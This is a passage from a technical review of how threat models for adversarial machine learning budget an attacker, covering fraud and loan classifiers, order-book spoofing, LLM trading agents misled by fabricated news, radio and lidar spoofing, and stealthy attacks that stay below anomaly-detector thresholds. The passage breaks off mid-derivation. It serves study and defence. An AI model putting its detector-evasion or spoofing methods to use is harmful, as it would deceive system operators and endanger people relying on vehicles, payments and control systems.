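Assuming a fixed gain is convenient but often wrong. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which shares its main title with the 2004 paper, points out that fraudsters may replace one huge transaction with many smaller, less suspicious ones. Splitting the 2,000-dollar fraud into ten 200-dollar payments cuts the total budget from 1,900 dollars to 1,000, because the formula subtracts the margin ten times. The formula would also count the price of a stolen card ten times, though the fraudster buys it once. A threat model for payments should therefore count costs and gains over a whole campaign.

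### Bots, payments and loans

Kireev and colleagues tested their attackers on three datasets, using prices estimated partly from darknet markets. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model that ignores every field the attacker can change.

| Dataset | Attacker's gain | Some assumed prices, in dollars | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, changeable fields ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
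| TwitterBot, 3,400 accounts | Number of followers | Likes per tweet 0.025; tweets 2 | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEE-CIS, 600,000 payments | Payment amount | Device type 0.10; email domain 0.20; card type 20 | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| HomeCredit, 300,000 loan applicants | Loan amount | Phone number 10; car ownership 100; education 1,000 | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For TwitterBot, the best defence is to ignore the fields an attacker can change, which lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. This defence doesn't require an estimate of the attacker's budget. The other two models depend more on those fields.

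The attack changes one field at a time and picks the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. It requires access to the model's scores but not its internals. On IEEE-CIS, it succeeded 45.3% of the time with a budget of 10 dollars and 56.6% with 30 dollars, averaged over three types of model.

The price list makes the first result more alarming. A new card costs more than 10 dollars, so the attacker could change only the device type and the email domain, for 30 cents at most. All three changes together cost 20.30 dollars, so the 30-dollar budget covers them. The paper nonetheless reports 68.2% success with no budget limit, which is hard to reconcile with those prices.

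Successful attacks on one neural network for these payments earned an average of 125 dollars. That average excludes failed attempts, the cost of querying the model, and the risk of getting caught, although Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from detection.

The defence was to train models on adversarial examples, using either a single budget for all records or the per-record budget $g(x)-\tau$. The single budget worked against attackers who had no more than that to spend. It protected loans poorly against attackers seeking profit, and a model trained with a budget of 4,000 dollars could leave them with more profit than an undefended model. A single budget gives the largest loans the same protection as the smallest, although attackers can justify spending the most on the largest.

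Training with per-record budgets did better. On the loan data, a margin of one million dollars reduced attack success by 40% without reducing accuracy. A margin that high gives a zero budget to every loan under a million, so the training concentrates on the few largest loans. Kireev and colleagues recommend per-record budgets when the attacker's objective is unknown, because they also performed comparably well against attackers with a fixed budget. The recommendation depends partly on the assumption that the attacker's gain is fixed. When the attacker could raise the payment amount at a cost of one dollar per dollar added, training against a smaller margin no longer reliably gave more protection.

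A budget measured in money requires someone to write a price list for field changes by hand. *CaFA* instead measures effort automatically, combining how far fields move on a standardised scale with how many of them change. This measure works on any table but doesn't account for differences in price. A new card type and a new email domain each count as one changed field, although the card type costs a hundred times as much on the IEEE-CIS price list.

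### Orders in a market

In financial markets, an attack can require a lot of money and spend almost none of it. An early study, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, shows why the two amounts need separate measures. The researchers attacked simple price-prediction models that they had trained on Nasdaq order books from 2019. An order book lists how many shares traders are offering to buy and sell at each price. The models read one number from it every hundredth of a second for a minute, then predicted whether the price would rise, fall or barely move over the next ten seconds. The number was a size-weighted average of the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices:

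$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the number of shares on offer or in demand at price $p_i$.

An attacker can't write to this series directly but can place orders that change it. Suppose buyers want 100 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 100 at $9.02, so the average is $9.01. An order to buy another 100 shares at $9.00 pulls the average down to about $9.007 without any trade. In the study's simulation, an attacker's order stays in every later snapshot until a trade occurs at its price, after which it is treated as filled and removed.

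Goldblum and colleagues measured an attack in three ways. Its cost is the fall in the value of the attacker's cash and shares by the end of the minute, excluding fees. The capital required is the dollar value of all orders placed, which the attacker would need if every order were filled. The relative size is the attacker's share of all orders on the book. The average cost was less than a dollar, because few orders were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. A limit on cost would have barely restricted the attacker, so they capped the capital required at $100,000.

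To check that the optimisation mattered, they also placed orders at random, with a budget of more than two million dollars. These are the results for one kind of neural network:

| Stock | Normal accuracy | With random orders | With optimised orders | Average capital for a successful optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
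| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Nvidia was harder to attack partly because its shares cost about 180 dollars each, compared with 9 dollars for Ford. An attacker had to order whole shares and so could move Nvidia's average only in coarse steps.

The optimised orders did far more damage than random orders and used far less capital. But random orders still reduced the accuracy of the Ford and General Electric models almost to 33.3%, the rate expected from guessing among three outcomes. Goldblum and colleagues therefore understate the damage when they conclude that random orders barely hurt the models.

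The optimised attacker also had impossible advantages, as the study acknowledges. They knew the correct prediction in advance, saw the whole minute before placing the first order, and had the model's parameters. In a more realistic version, the attacker prepared one fixed pattern of orders from past data and tried it on other models. For Ford stock, a pattern built against one neural network changed a different network's correct predictions to the attacker's chosen answer 40.5% of the time, with orders that made up about 0.8% of the order book. The study reports no comparison with random orders for this version, and it did not test whether anyone could profit from the wrong predictions.

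An attacker whose average cost is near zero can still lose heavily when the market fills its fake orders. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) models a manipulator who places a genuine order on one side of the book and a fake one on the other only if the expected loss on the fake order is small enough relative to the expected gain on the genuine one. This manipulation, called spoofing, has been illegal in the United States since 2010, so an estimate of the attacker's costs should also include legal risk.

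Attack costs differ between automated markets. *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) studies services that move tokens between blockchains. It defines an attacker's profit as revenue minus the costs of the attack, which include network fees, auction bids and an allowance for adverse price movements and missed opportunities.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) considers an attacker who has no money or brokerage account and can only post in public. The targets are trading agents that use a language model to read news and then place orders. Across 15 US stocks, fabricated information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, and each fake item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the attacker's chosen direction. The main target was a simple agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now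 dated model.

The 16,000 dollars is the size of the trade, not the victim's loss or the attacker's profit. Wang and Saxena suggest that an attacker could profit by betting on a fall before posting the bad news, but that takes capital and a brokerage account, which their threat model rules out. The attacker they specify can therefore do harm but cannot profit from it. A limit on capital would not prevent the harm, and because one post can reach every agent that reads the feed, the cost per victim falls as more agents read it.

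### Estimating what an attacker pays

Defenders have to guess an attacker's costs, which the attacker roughly knows. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on those costs. This holds when the attacker's budget is fixed. A model that withstands an attacker who pays 5 dollars for a change also withstands one who pays 20 on the same budget, because the second attacker can't afford any change that the first can't. A profit-seeking attacker's budget also depends on the gain from the attack, so the defender needs an upper bound on that gain as well.

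A defender who assumes that attackers can change fields for free must ignore every changeable field to be safe, which lowers accuracy on IEEE-CIS from 75.5% to 68.5%. A higher cost estimate lets the model use more of its data but makes it vulnerable if the estimate is wrong. In the experiments, attackers with 1,000 dollars to spend made high profits against models trained for a 10-dollar budget.

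Automation can make a good estimate of an attacker's costs obsolete. Suppose that disguising a 200-dollar fraud by hand takes 150 dollars' worth of work. An attacker who wants a profit of at least 100 dollars per fraud won't do it. If a 10,000-dollar tool can disguise 1,000 such frauds, the cost falls to 10 dollars each and all of them become worthwhile. Kireev and colleagues price a new email domain at 20 cents partly because registering an address "typically cannot be automated". A defender who relies on that price should check whether it still holds.

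The cost of a lie is harder to estimate from market prices. In their loan experiments, Kireev and colleagues charge one dollar for each extra dollar of income, which suits an applicant who actually acquires the money but not one who invents it. For a liar, the main cost is the risk of detection, which Dritsoula et al. (2017) weigh against the benefit of an attack. If a lender checks one application in ten, and getting caught costs the applicant 5,000 dollars, any lie has an expected cost of 500 dollars. If the lender also checks every stated income above 200,000 dollars, a lie above that line costs 5,000. A sensible limit on false income therefore depends on the lender's checks and cannot be derived from the standard deviation or range of past incomes.

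Some attackers don't calculate at all, and a defence designed for attackers who do can fail badly. Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering as a game and design their filter for a rational spammer, who would disguise any message that is easy to disguise. The filter therefore treats an obvious spam message that arrives undisguised as innocent and lets it through. They acknowledge that real adversaries often act suboptimally and leave that problem to future work.

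Other attackers will accept a loss because they want to do damage. Kireev and colleagues require $\tau$ to be zero or more, so their profit-seeker never pays 250 dollars to commit a 200-dollar fraud, but a competitor who wants to discredit the payment system might. The defender could count the damage as part of the attacker's gain, but would then have to guess its dollar value to the attacker. A fixed budget is simpler here because the defender only has to estimate how much the saboteur can spend.

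### People who respond to a published rule

Strategic classification studies a similar calculation by people who need not be attackers. An institution publishes a rule, such as the score an applicant needs for a loan, and people change their features to meet it when the result is worth the money or effort. Kireev and colleagues note that this literature usually sets the gain at $+1$ for a favourable decision and $-1$ for an unfavourable one. Getting a favourable decision instead of an unfavourable one is therefore worth 2 to everybody, so everybody has the same budget. This simplification is reasonable when people compete for similar prizes, but it can't represent the difference between a 200-dollar fraud and a 2,000-dollar one.

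The two approaches also differ on whether a change is bad. A fraudster who switches devices is still committing fraud, but a borrower who pays off a credit card to meet a published rule may have become a safer one, in which case the lender should want the rule to reward the change. Making the rule harder to satisfy would deter some people from gaming it, but it would also make honest applicants spend money to prove that they already qualify. A threat model that treats every change in features as an attack omits that expense.

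## Budgets measured in signal power and sensor physics

Attackers who reach a system through its antennas or sensors face physical as well as financial limits. Their signal has to arrive with enough power, from the right direction and at the right moment, after passing through air and electronics that distort it.

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) considers a transmitter that sends a message to a friendly receiver while an eavesdropper listens. The eavesdropper uses a neural network to identify the signal's modulation, the scheme by which a radio wave carries bits. The transmitter is the attacker, and adds a perturbation to its signal so that the network misclassifies the modulation.

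Nobody looks at this signal, so the perturbation can be obvious, but it has to fool the eavesdropper while leaving the message readable to the friendly receiver. Flowers and colleagues therefore replace human perception with the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the receiver gets wrong. This tests whether the signal still works, like the requirement that disguised malware still run.

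### Where the perturbation enters

Flowers and colleagues also separate attacks by launch point, because this determines what happens to the perturbation before it reaches the classifier.

An attacker with direct access changes the numbers at the classifier's input, so nothing distorts the perturbation and the friendly receiver never gets it. Such attacks help find a classifier's worst case, but they assume the attacker has already compromised the eavesdropper's equipment.

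In a "self protect" attack, the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, so the two are synchronized. Noise and receiver errors still alter the perturbation, which also reaches the friendly receiver.

In a "cover" attack, a separate device sends the perturbation, perhaps to hide several small transmitters that don't have enough spare power to send it themselves. The perturbation has to work whatever the time shift between it and the signal it hides. Flowers and colleagues left this case to future work.

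The attacker's position also matters. An attacker who knows where the eavesdropper is can point a directional antenna at it and cause little interference at the friendly receiver. A threat model should therefore state whether its power limit applies at the transmitter or at the target.

Xie (2025), in *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks*, targets an armband that recognises hand gestures from the electrical activity of muscles. A one-milliwatt transmitter cut the armband's accuracy from 97.8% to 58.3% at 1 metre, but at 3 metres accuracy was back above 85%. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker at 3 metres would need about nine times the power to deliver the same signal. The study covers one device and a small dataset, so its figures may not hold elsewhere. Xie also limits the perturbation to between 1% and 10%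 of the muscle signal "for imperceptibility", although no person inspects that signal.

### From a power ratio to a step size

Radio engineers usually express one signal's power relative to another's in decibels (dB). Ten decibels means ten times the power, and three decibels means about twice. Flowers and colleagues set the perturbation budget as the ratio of signal energy to perturbation energy. They convert that ratio into a step size $\epsilon$ for the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every input value once, by $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss.

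The classifier reads the radio wave as a series of samples, each made up of two values. Moving both values by $\epsilon$ gives the perturbation an energy of $\epsilon^2+\epsilon^2=2\epsilon^2$ per sample. A symbol, the piece of signal that carries one or more bits, spans $s$ samples, so the perturbation's energy per symbol is

$$E = 2s\epsilon^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{E}{2s}}$$

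If the signal has one unit of energy per symbol, a ratio of 10 dB leaves the perturbation with $E = 10^{-10/10} = 0.1$. With eight samples per symbol,

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{16}}\approx 0.079$$

The step size is hard to interpret without the sampling rate. With four samples per symbol, a step of 0.079 would carry half as much energy, for a ratio of about 13 dB.

A limit on total energy still defines a norm ball, with $p=2$, because energy is a sum of squares. But the radius now depends on energy the attacker has to supply, and any power a transmitter uses for the perturbation is unavailable for the message.

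With direct access and a 10 dB ratio, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy below that of random guessing among 11 modulation types. Random noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to reduce accuracy as much.

The attack required more power over a simulated radio channel. For a simple modulation that carries one bit per symbol, a sender using an 8 dB perturbation had to raise its transmission power by about 2 dB, or nearly 60%, to keep its original bit error rate. An eavesdropper with noisy reception still identified the signal 20% of the time. Reducing that rate to about zero took a 4 dB perturbation and roughly two and a half times the original transmission power.

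For a modulation that carries four bits per symbol, a 4 dB perturbation corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise. Under many conditions, the perturbation impaired the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper.

The eavesdropper's imprecision can also weaken the attack. When its window on the signal started four samples late, its accuracy against a 12 dB perturbation rose by 20%. A test with direct access would not show this effect or the damage to the message.

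### Bits and packets

The bit error rate can be the wrong measure of function. Wi-Fi devices can infer what people in a room are doing from the way their bodies alter the radio channel. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, study a router that protects against this by perturbing the preamble, a known signal at the start of each packet from which the receiving device estimates the channel. The receiver needs the same estimate to read the packet's data, so too strong a perturbation would disrupt the connection.

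Kim and colleagues sent packets of 8,000 bits over real radio hardware. If each bit failed independently with probability $b$, a whole packet would arrive intact with probability $(1-b)^{8000}$. The measured results were very different:

| Perturbation relative to preamble | Bit error rate | Packet success if errors were evenly spread | Measured packet success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 dB | 0.0003 | 9% | 99.7% |
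| −3 dB | 0.0006 | 1% | 96.3% |

The errors clustered because they came from bad channel estimates. Most packets had no errors, but when the perturbation spoiled the estimate, the receiver misread much of the packet that followed. Kim and colleagues found packets with around 3,700 to 4,000 wrong bits, about as many as guessing would produce.

Many failed packets must have had far fewer wrong bits than the worst ones, because the published rates imply an average of about 800 wrong bits per failed packet at the weaker setting and 130 at the stronger one. These averages assume that both rates come from the same packets.

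A limit on the bit error rate would misjudge this attack. An engineer who assumed independent errors would reject the weaker perturbation, although it lost only 0.3% of packets. The stronger perturbation only doubled the bit error rate but raised packet loss twelvefold, to 3.7%. The right measure depends on how the receiver uses the data. Software that resends any damaged packet needs a limit on packet loss, whereas an audio link that tolerates scattered errors may need a limit on wrong bits.

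The 99.7% figure also comes from a fairly mild attack, which cut the activity classifier's accuracy by a little over half. Reducing the classifier to random guessing required −2 dB. Kim and colleagues report reliable delivery at that level when the antennas work together to strengthen the data, but the figures in the table come from a mode in which the antennas carry separate streams.

Their power ratios cover only the preamble and ignore the rest of the packet, so they can't be compared directly with those of Flowers and colleagues. Kim and colleagues point out that two perturbations with the same average ratio can affect the connection differently, since one may concentrate its power in a few moments or frequencies. A threat model may therefore need to limit peak power too.

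### A neural receiver

Some proposed 5G receivers use a neural network to work out which bits a noisy signal carries, then pass the result to an error-correcting decoder. Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, attack two such receivers. They measure success by the block error rate, the share of data blocks that the decoder fails to recover. The budget is

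$$\|\delta\|_2^2 \le N\cdot 10^{\text{PSR}/10}$$

where $N$ is the number of received signal values, 3,584 in their experiments, and PSR is the perturbation-to-signal ratio in decibels. Flowers and colleagues put the signal on top of the fraction, so their 10 dB corresponds to −10 dB here.

Standard gradient attacks did no better than random noise of equal power, which made the decoder look more robust than it was. Its calculations had shrunk the gradient almost to zero, so the attacks had no useful direction to follow. Saini and colleagues then targeted the values entering the decoder. Against one receiver, the new attack made about half the blocks fail at −10 dB, even in channel conditions not used to develop it. Random noise needed −1.5 dB, about seven times the power, to do the same. A power budget therefore gives a defender little assurance if the test attack uses that power inefficiently.

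Saini and colleagues add the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas and assume perfect timing. A real jammer's signal would first pass through its own radio channel, which would restrict the perturbations it could deliver. Saini and colleagues conclude that the receiver model is vulnerable, but do not claim that the attack could be carried out over the air. Their setup is close to what Flowers and colleagues call direct access, except that the perturbation enters at the antennas instead of the network's input.

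### How many false points a lidar will accept

Lidar sensors measure distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its echo. An echo that returns after time $t$ puts the object at a distance of

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An error of one nanosecond moves the object by 15 centimetres. The sensor combines many such measurements into a cloud of points, in which software looks for cars and pedestrians. An attacker can "spoof" the sensor by firing other laser pulses at it, which it records as points at false distances.

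A lidar spoofer that only sends back the pulses it receives can't create a fake object nearer than itself, because its replies arrive too late. To create a nearer one, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) relied on such predictions against the VLP-16, an early rotating lidar, and argued that the attack would extend to a more advanced model of similar design. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) could stably inject at most 200 points into the same sensor and set that as its attacker's limit. Later papers adopted 200 points as a standard budget and assumed that the attacker could arrange them in any pattern. A nearby car normally produces about 2,000 points, so these attacks depended on software that mistook a much sparser pattern for a car.

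In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested these assumptions on nine lidars. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points, about thirty times the old budget, across more than 80 degrees. This was enough to draw a complete car without exploiting any weakness in the software. A defence that assumes spoofers cannot produce a realistic car would no longer be safe on this sensor.

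The assumption about chosen patterns had the opposite fault. Of the seven lidars in the injection tests, only the VLP-16 allowed it.

| Lidar | Feature that prevents a chosen pattern | False points injected | Largest distance error from random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | None |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 9,711 | None |
| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 45.0 m |
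| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 5.3 m |
| L515 | Random timing | 321 | 20.1 m |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 57.7 m |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | Not applicable |

Random timing varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next pulse will come. A pulse fingerprint is a pattern, apparently the spacing between a pair of pulses, that the lidar uses to identify its own light. On the VLP-32c, one attack pulse affects two measurements at once and always puts both points at the same distance.

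The number of points is a poor budget by itself. The Horizon recorded the most false points, but at random distances, so the attacker could not draw anything with them. On the VLP-16, false points landed within roughly 10 centimetres of their intended distance in each scan, while the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues combine these errors in a model of where an intended point $x$ actually appears:

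$$x' = x + (\delta_{\text{rand}}+\delta_{\text{inner}}+\delta_{\text{inter}})\,g(x)$$

The three errors come from random timing, inaccuracy within a scan, and movement between scans. The factor $g(x)$ is the direction from the lidar to the point, because a false echo can change a point's distance but not its direction. For a lidar with fingerprinting, the model also keeps only a random subset of the intended points. The model describes the attacker's feasible set much better than a norm ball around the point cloud does. An earlier model used guessed values for the errors that were too large, which generally made attacks look less successful.

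These measurements do not isolate the effect of each feature. For example, the OS1-32 uses an unusual wavelength, which may help explain its low count. Fingerprinting on the XT32 was also imperfect, because random pulses sometimes had the right spacing. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues suspect that its designers wanted to prevent interference between neighbouring lidars and did not have attackers in mind. The defender also has a power budget, because a more complex fingerprint would take more laser power, which eye safety limits.

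Random timing is also much less effective at stopping an attacker who wants to hide an object. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used rapid pulses, with no knowledge of the lidar's timing, to remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. An earlier method, which used a continuous laser, hid only a small metal plate, for less than four seconds, and would need about ten times the average power for a similar effect. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) adds that the false points left by rapid pulses are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud, so software that receives only the cloud has little basis for telling them apart.

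### Range, aim and heat

Laboratory measurements did not show whether an attacker could hit a lidar on a moving car. Earlier physical tests had reached at most 15 metres and 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) extended this to 110 metres and 60 km/h with a roadside device that tracked the car automatically. At 110 metres, a device aimed one degree off misses by almost 2 metres.

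They tried to hide a pedestrian from two lidars, each paired with its own detection software. The AT128 has fingerprinting and the Horizon does not. These are the results at 60 km/h:

| Distance from lidar to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
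| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The evidence for the Horizon is strong down to about 20 metres, the braking distance at 60 km/h if reaction time is ignored. The AT128 results are harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time without any attack. If attack success means that the software missed the pedestrian, the 50% success rate at that distance is no evidence that the attack had any effect. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop in success mainly to their device, which sometimes failed to detect the lidar's light and so did not fire.

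Heat also limits the attacker. Firing pulses more often makes them more likely to match a fingerprint by chance, but it overheats the laser and weakens it. An attacker who didn't know the lidar's timing removed at most about 20% of the points from the AT128 and XT32 with rapid pulses. An attacker who knew the timing could let the laser cool while the lidar scanned elsewhere, and removed 100% of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's within a 20-degree window. Widening the window to 60 degrees cut the XT32's removal rate to 38%. Knowledge and physical capability are therefore not independent in a threat model, because knowing the lidar's timing lets an attacker remove more points with the same laser.

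The attack was easier because the road was straight and flat and the attacker knew the height of the lidar. A threat model based on these results should include those conditions and not use the same range for a winding road.

Spoofing had often failed to mislead a vehicle about its own position in places with many landmarks, such as city streets. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made it considerably more successful there by coordinating how the false points changed over time.

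Attackers' hardware limits have changed so quickly that it is risky to base a defence on them. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a protected lidar chip and assumes an attacker who can fire pulses with any timing and intensity and knows how the defence is built, but can't predict the random parameters that the lidar picks for each shot. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, with the random parameters as the key, and the defender doesn't have to forecast how good spoofers will become. The defence aims to use only echoes of the lidar's own laser. That would prevent false distances, but an attacker with unlimited intensity might still blind the sensor so that it records no true echoes.

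### Radar, cameras and satellite positioning

Radar also times echoes, but the attacker has a power advantage at long range. An echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. An attacker's signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of distance.

Satellite positioning signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them, so power is rarely an attacker's hardest limit. Timing is more demanding, because a receiver calculates distance from a signal's travel time and an error of one microsecond changes the result by 300 metres. *SoK* (2022), a review of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, describes GPS spoofing as more mature than other kinds. A threat model for a vehicle should therefore include it unless there is a good reason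 not to.

An ordinary camera emits no pulse for an attacker to predict. The attacker has to put light or an object in its field of view, and any projected light has to show up against daylight. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), most spoofing attacks on cameras target image-processing algorithms, such as those that recognise faces or estimate motion.

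A power budget also covers only attackers who transmit something. *SoK* notes that an attacker can create the same false lidar points with a laser, by changing an object's shape, or by placing an object in the scene. The 2021 survey describes a specially shaped object that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the whole vehicle from lidar 80% of the time.

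## Budgets set by automated detectors

Many control systems run software that predicts the next reading and can flag a false signal even when that signal is physically possible. Where this software is the only check on the readings, it determines how far an attacker can falsify them without raising an alarm. A threat model can use that limit as the perturbation budget. The budget then measures stealthiness, meaning how hard it is for an automated detector to tell an attack from normal operation.

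### Predictions and alarms

Consider a water tank with a level sensor and a pump. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat{x}_t$ of the level, corrects it after each reading and sets the pump accordingly. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, describe the usual method for linear systems:

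$$r_t = y_t - C\hat{x}_t, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = A\hat{x}_t + Bu_t + Lr_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the reading the controller receives and $C\hat{x}_t$ is the reading it predicted. The difference, $r_t$, is the residual. $A$ describes how the system changes by itself, $B$ the effect of the control command $u_t$, and $L$ how strongly the residual corrects the estimate. A Kalman filter uses the $L$ that minimizes the average squared error of the estimate.

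Sensors are noisy, so the residual is rarely zero. The detector scales it by its normal variation $\Sigma_r$ and raises an alarm above a threshold $\alpha$:

$$z_t = r_t^{\top}\Sigma_r^{-1}r_t > \alpha$$

With one sensor, $z_t$ is the squared residual divided by its usual variance. If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), $z_t$ has a chi-squared distribution, and a threshold of 3.84 produces false alarms on 5% of readings. If the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the alarm goes off whenever a reading is more than 3.9 cm from the prediction.

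### The threshold as the attacker's budget

An attacker who can read and overwrite the sensor, and who knows the filter, can compute the same prediction as the controller. In a zero-alarm attack, they discard the true reading and send the prediction plus an error of their choice:

$$\bar{y}_t = C\hat{x}_t + \Sigma_r^{1/2}\bar{\delta}_t, \qquad \bar{\delta}_t^{\top}\bar{\delta}_t \le \alpha$$

Substituting this into the detector's formula gives $z_t=\bar{\delta}_t^{\top}\bar{\delta}_t$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. The attacker is again limited to a norm ball, but the ball is centred on the controller's prediction instead of the true reading. The false reading can therefore end up arbitrarily far from the true one, as long as the prediction moves with it.

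In the tank, suppose $A=1$, so the level changes only when the pump runs, and $L=0.2$. The attacker reports a level 3.9 cm above the prediction every time. Each report raises the estimate by about 0.78 cm, and the controller pumps out water to compensate. No true reading arrives to correct the error. After 100 readings, the tank is about 78 cm below its target and the detector has not raised an alarm.

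A defender can shrink this budget by lowering the threshold, at the price of more false alarms. At ten readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% already means one every two seconds, which no operator would tolerate. The defender may also not know the noise distribution. Renganathan and colleagues offer a threshold that works for any noise with the assumed variance:

$$\alpha = \frac{m}{p_{FA}}$$

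where $m$ is the number of sensors and $p_{FA}$ the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. These are the consequences for the tank:

| Tolerated false alarms | Assumption about the noise | Threshold $\alpha$ | Largest silent error | Drift after 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings | Gaussian | 3.84 | 3.9 cm | 0.8 m |
| 5% of readings | Variance only | 20 | 8.9 cm | 1.8 m |
| One a day | Gaussian | 23.6 | 9.7 cm | 1.9 m |
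| One a day | Variance only | 864,000 | 18.6 m | 372 m |

A guarantee of one false alarm a day under any noise at all would leave the attacker practically unrestricted.

Renganathan and colleagues simulated a system with two sensors and a 5% false-alarm target. The Gaussian threshold was 5.99 and the robust one was 40. With heavy-tailed noise, which produces extreme values more often, the Gaussian detector raised false alarms on 29.81% of readings and the robust one on 0.83%. However, the robust threshold also let an attacker who triggered no alarms drive the system into a visibly larger set of states. The 29.81% figure looks too high, because noise with the distribution and variance they state should exceed 5.99 only about 6% of the time. The simulated noise may have been stronger than intended. The trade-off doesn't depend on that figure, because some distributions with the right variance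 could push the Gaussian detector's false-alarm rate to 33%.

The plant in that simulation settles on its own, so errors fade and an attacker can cause only limited deviation. But the tank doesn't settle, so its level keeps drifting until the tank is empty.

### From one detector to all detectors

The tank attack avoids alarms only when the detector checks one reading at a time. Normal residuals average about zero, and the mean of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, so any software that calculated the mean would easily detect a value of 3.9 cm. The absence of alarms is also suspicious, because a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 independent readings without one.

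A threat model built on one detector becomes outdated when the defender installs another. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) avoids this by allowing the defender any detector, meaning any rule that turns the record of readings into a verdict of "attack" or "no attack". A detector that always outputs "attack" catches every attack but is useless, so both the probability of correct detection and the probability of a false alarm matter. The two probabilities are equal for a detector that ignores the data and guesses. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector does better than guessing.

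Attackers often cannot achieve strict stealthiness, so researchers also define a graded version. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) calls an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy if no detector's probability of detecting it ever exceeds that detector's false-alarm probability by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a detector that raises an alarm in 5% of normal runs can catch at most 15% of attacked ones.

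Nobody can test every detector, but it is possible to compare the data that detectors would receive. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of the whole record in normal operation and $Q$ its distribution under attack, with densities $p$ and $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) = \int q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy$$

The ratio inside the logarithm is how much more likely a record $y$ is under attack than in normal operation. The divergence is the average of this logarithm over the records that the attack produces. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which is also the exact condition for strict stealthiness.

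The best possible detector raises an alarm whenever $q(y) \ge p(y)$. Its detection probability exceeds its false-alarm probability by an amount called the total variation distance, which is never more than $\sqrt{1-e^{-KL}}$. Setting that expression to at most $\epsilon$ and rearranging gives a sufficient condition for $\epsilon$-stealthiness:

$$KL(Q\,\|\,P) \le \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

The attacker's budget is now an amount of divergence, and it holds whatever software the defender runs on those readings.

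### A limit per reading or a limit in total

Suppose that normal residuals are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and that an attack shifts each of them by $a$. One shifted residual adds $a^2/2$ to the divergence, so $n$ of them add up to $na^2/2$. (Khazraei and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in their proofs. This overstates the divergence, so their guarantees of stealth still hold.)

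For $\epsilon=0.1$, the total may be at most $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01005. The largest constant shift is therefore

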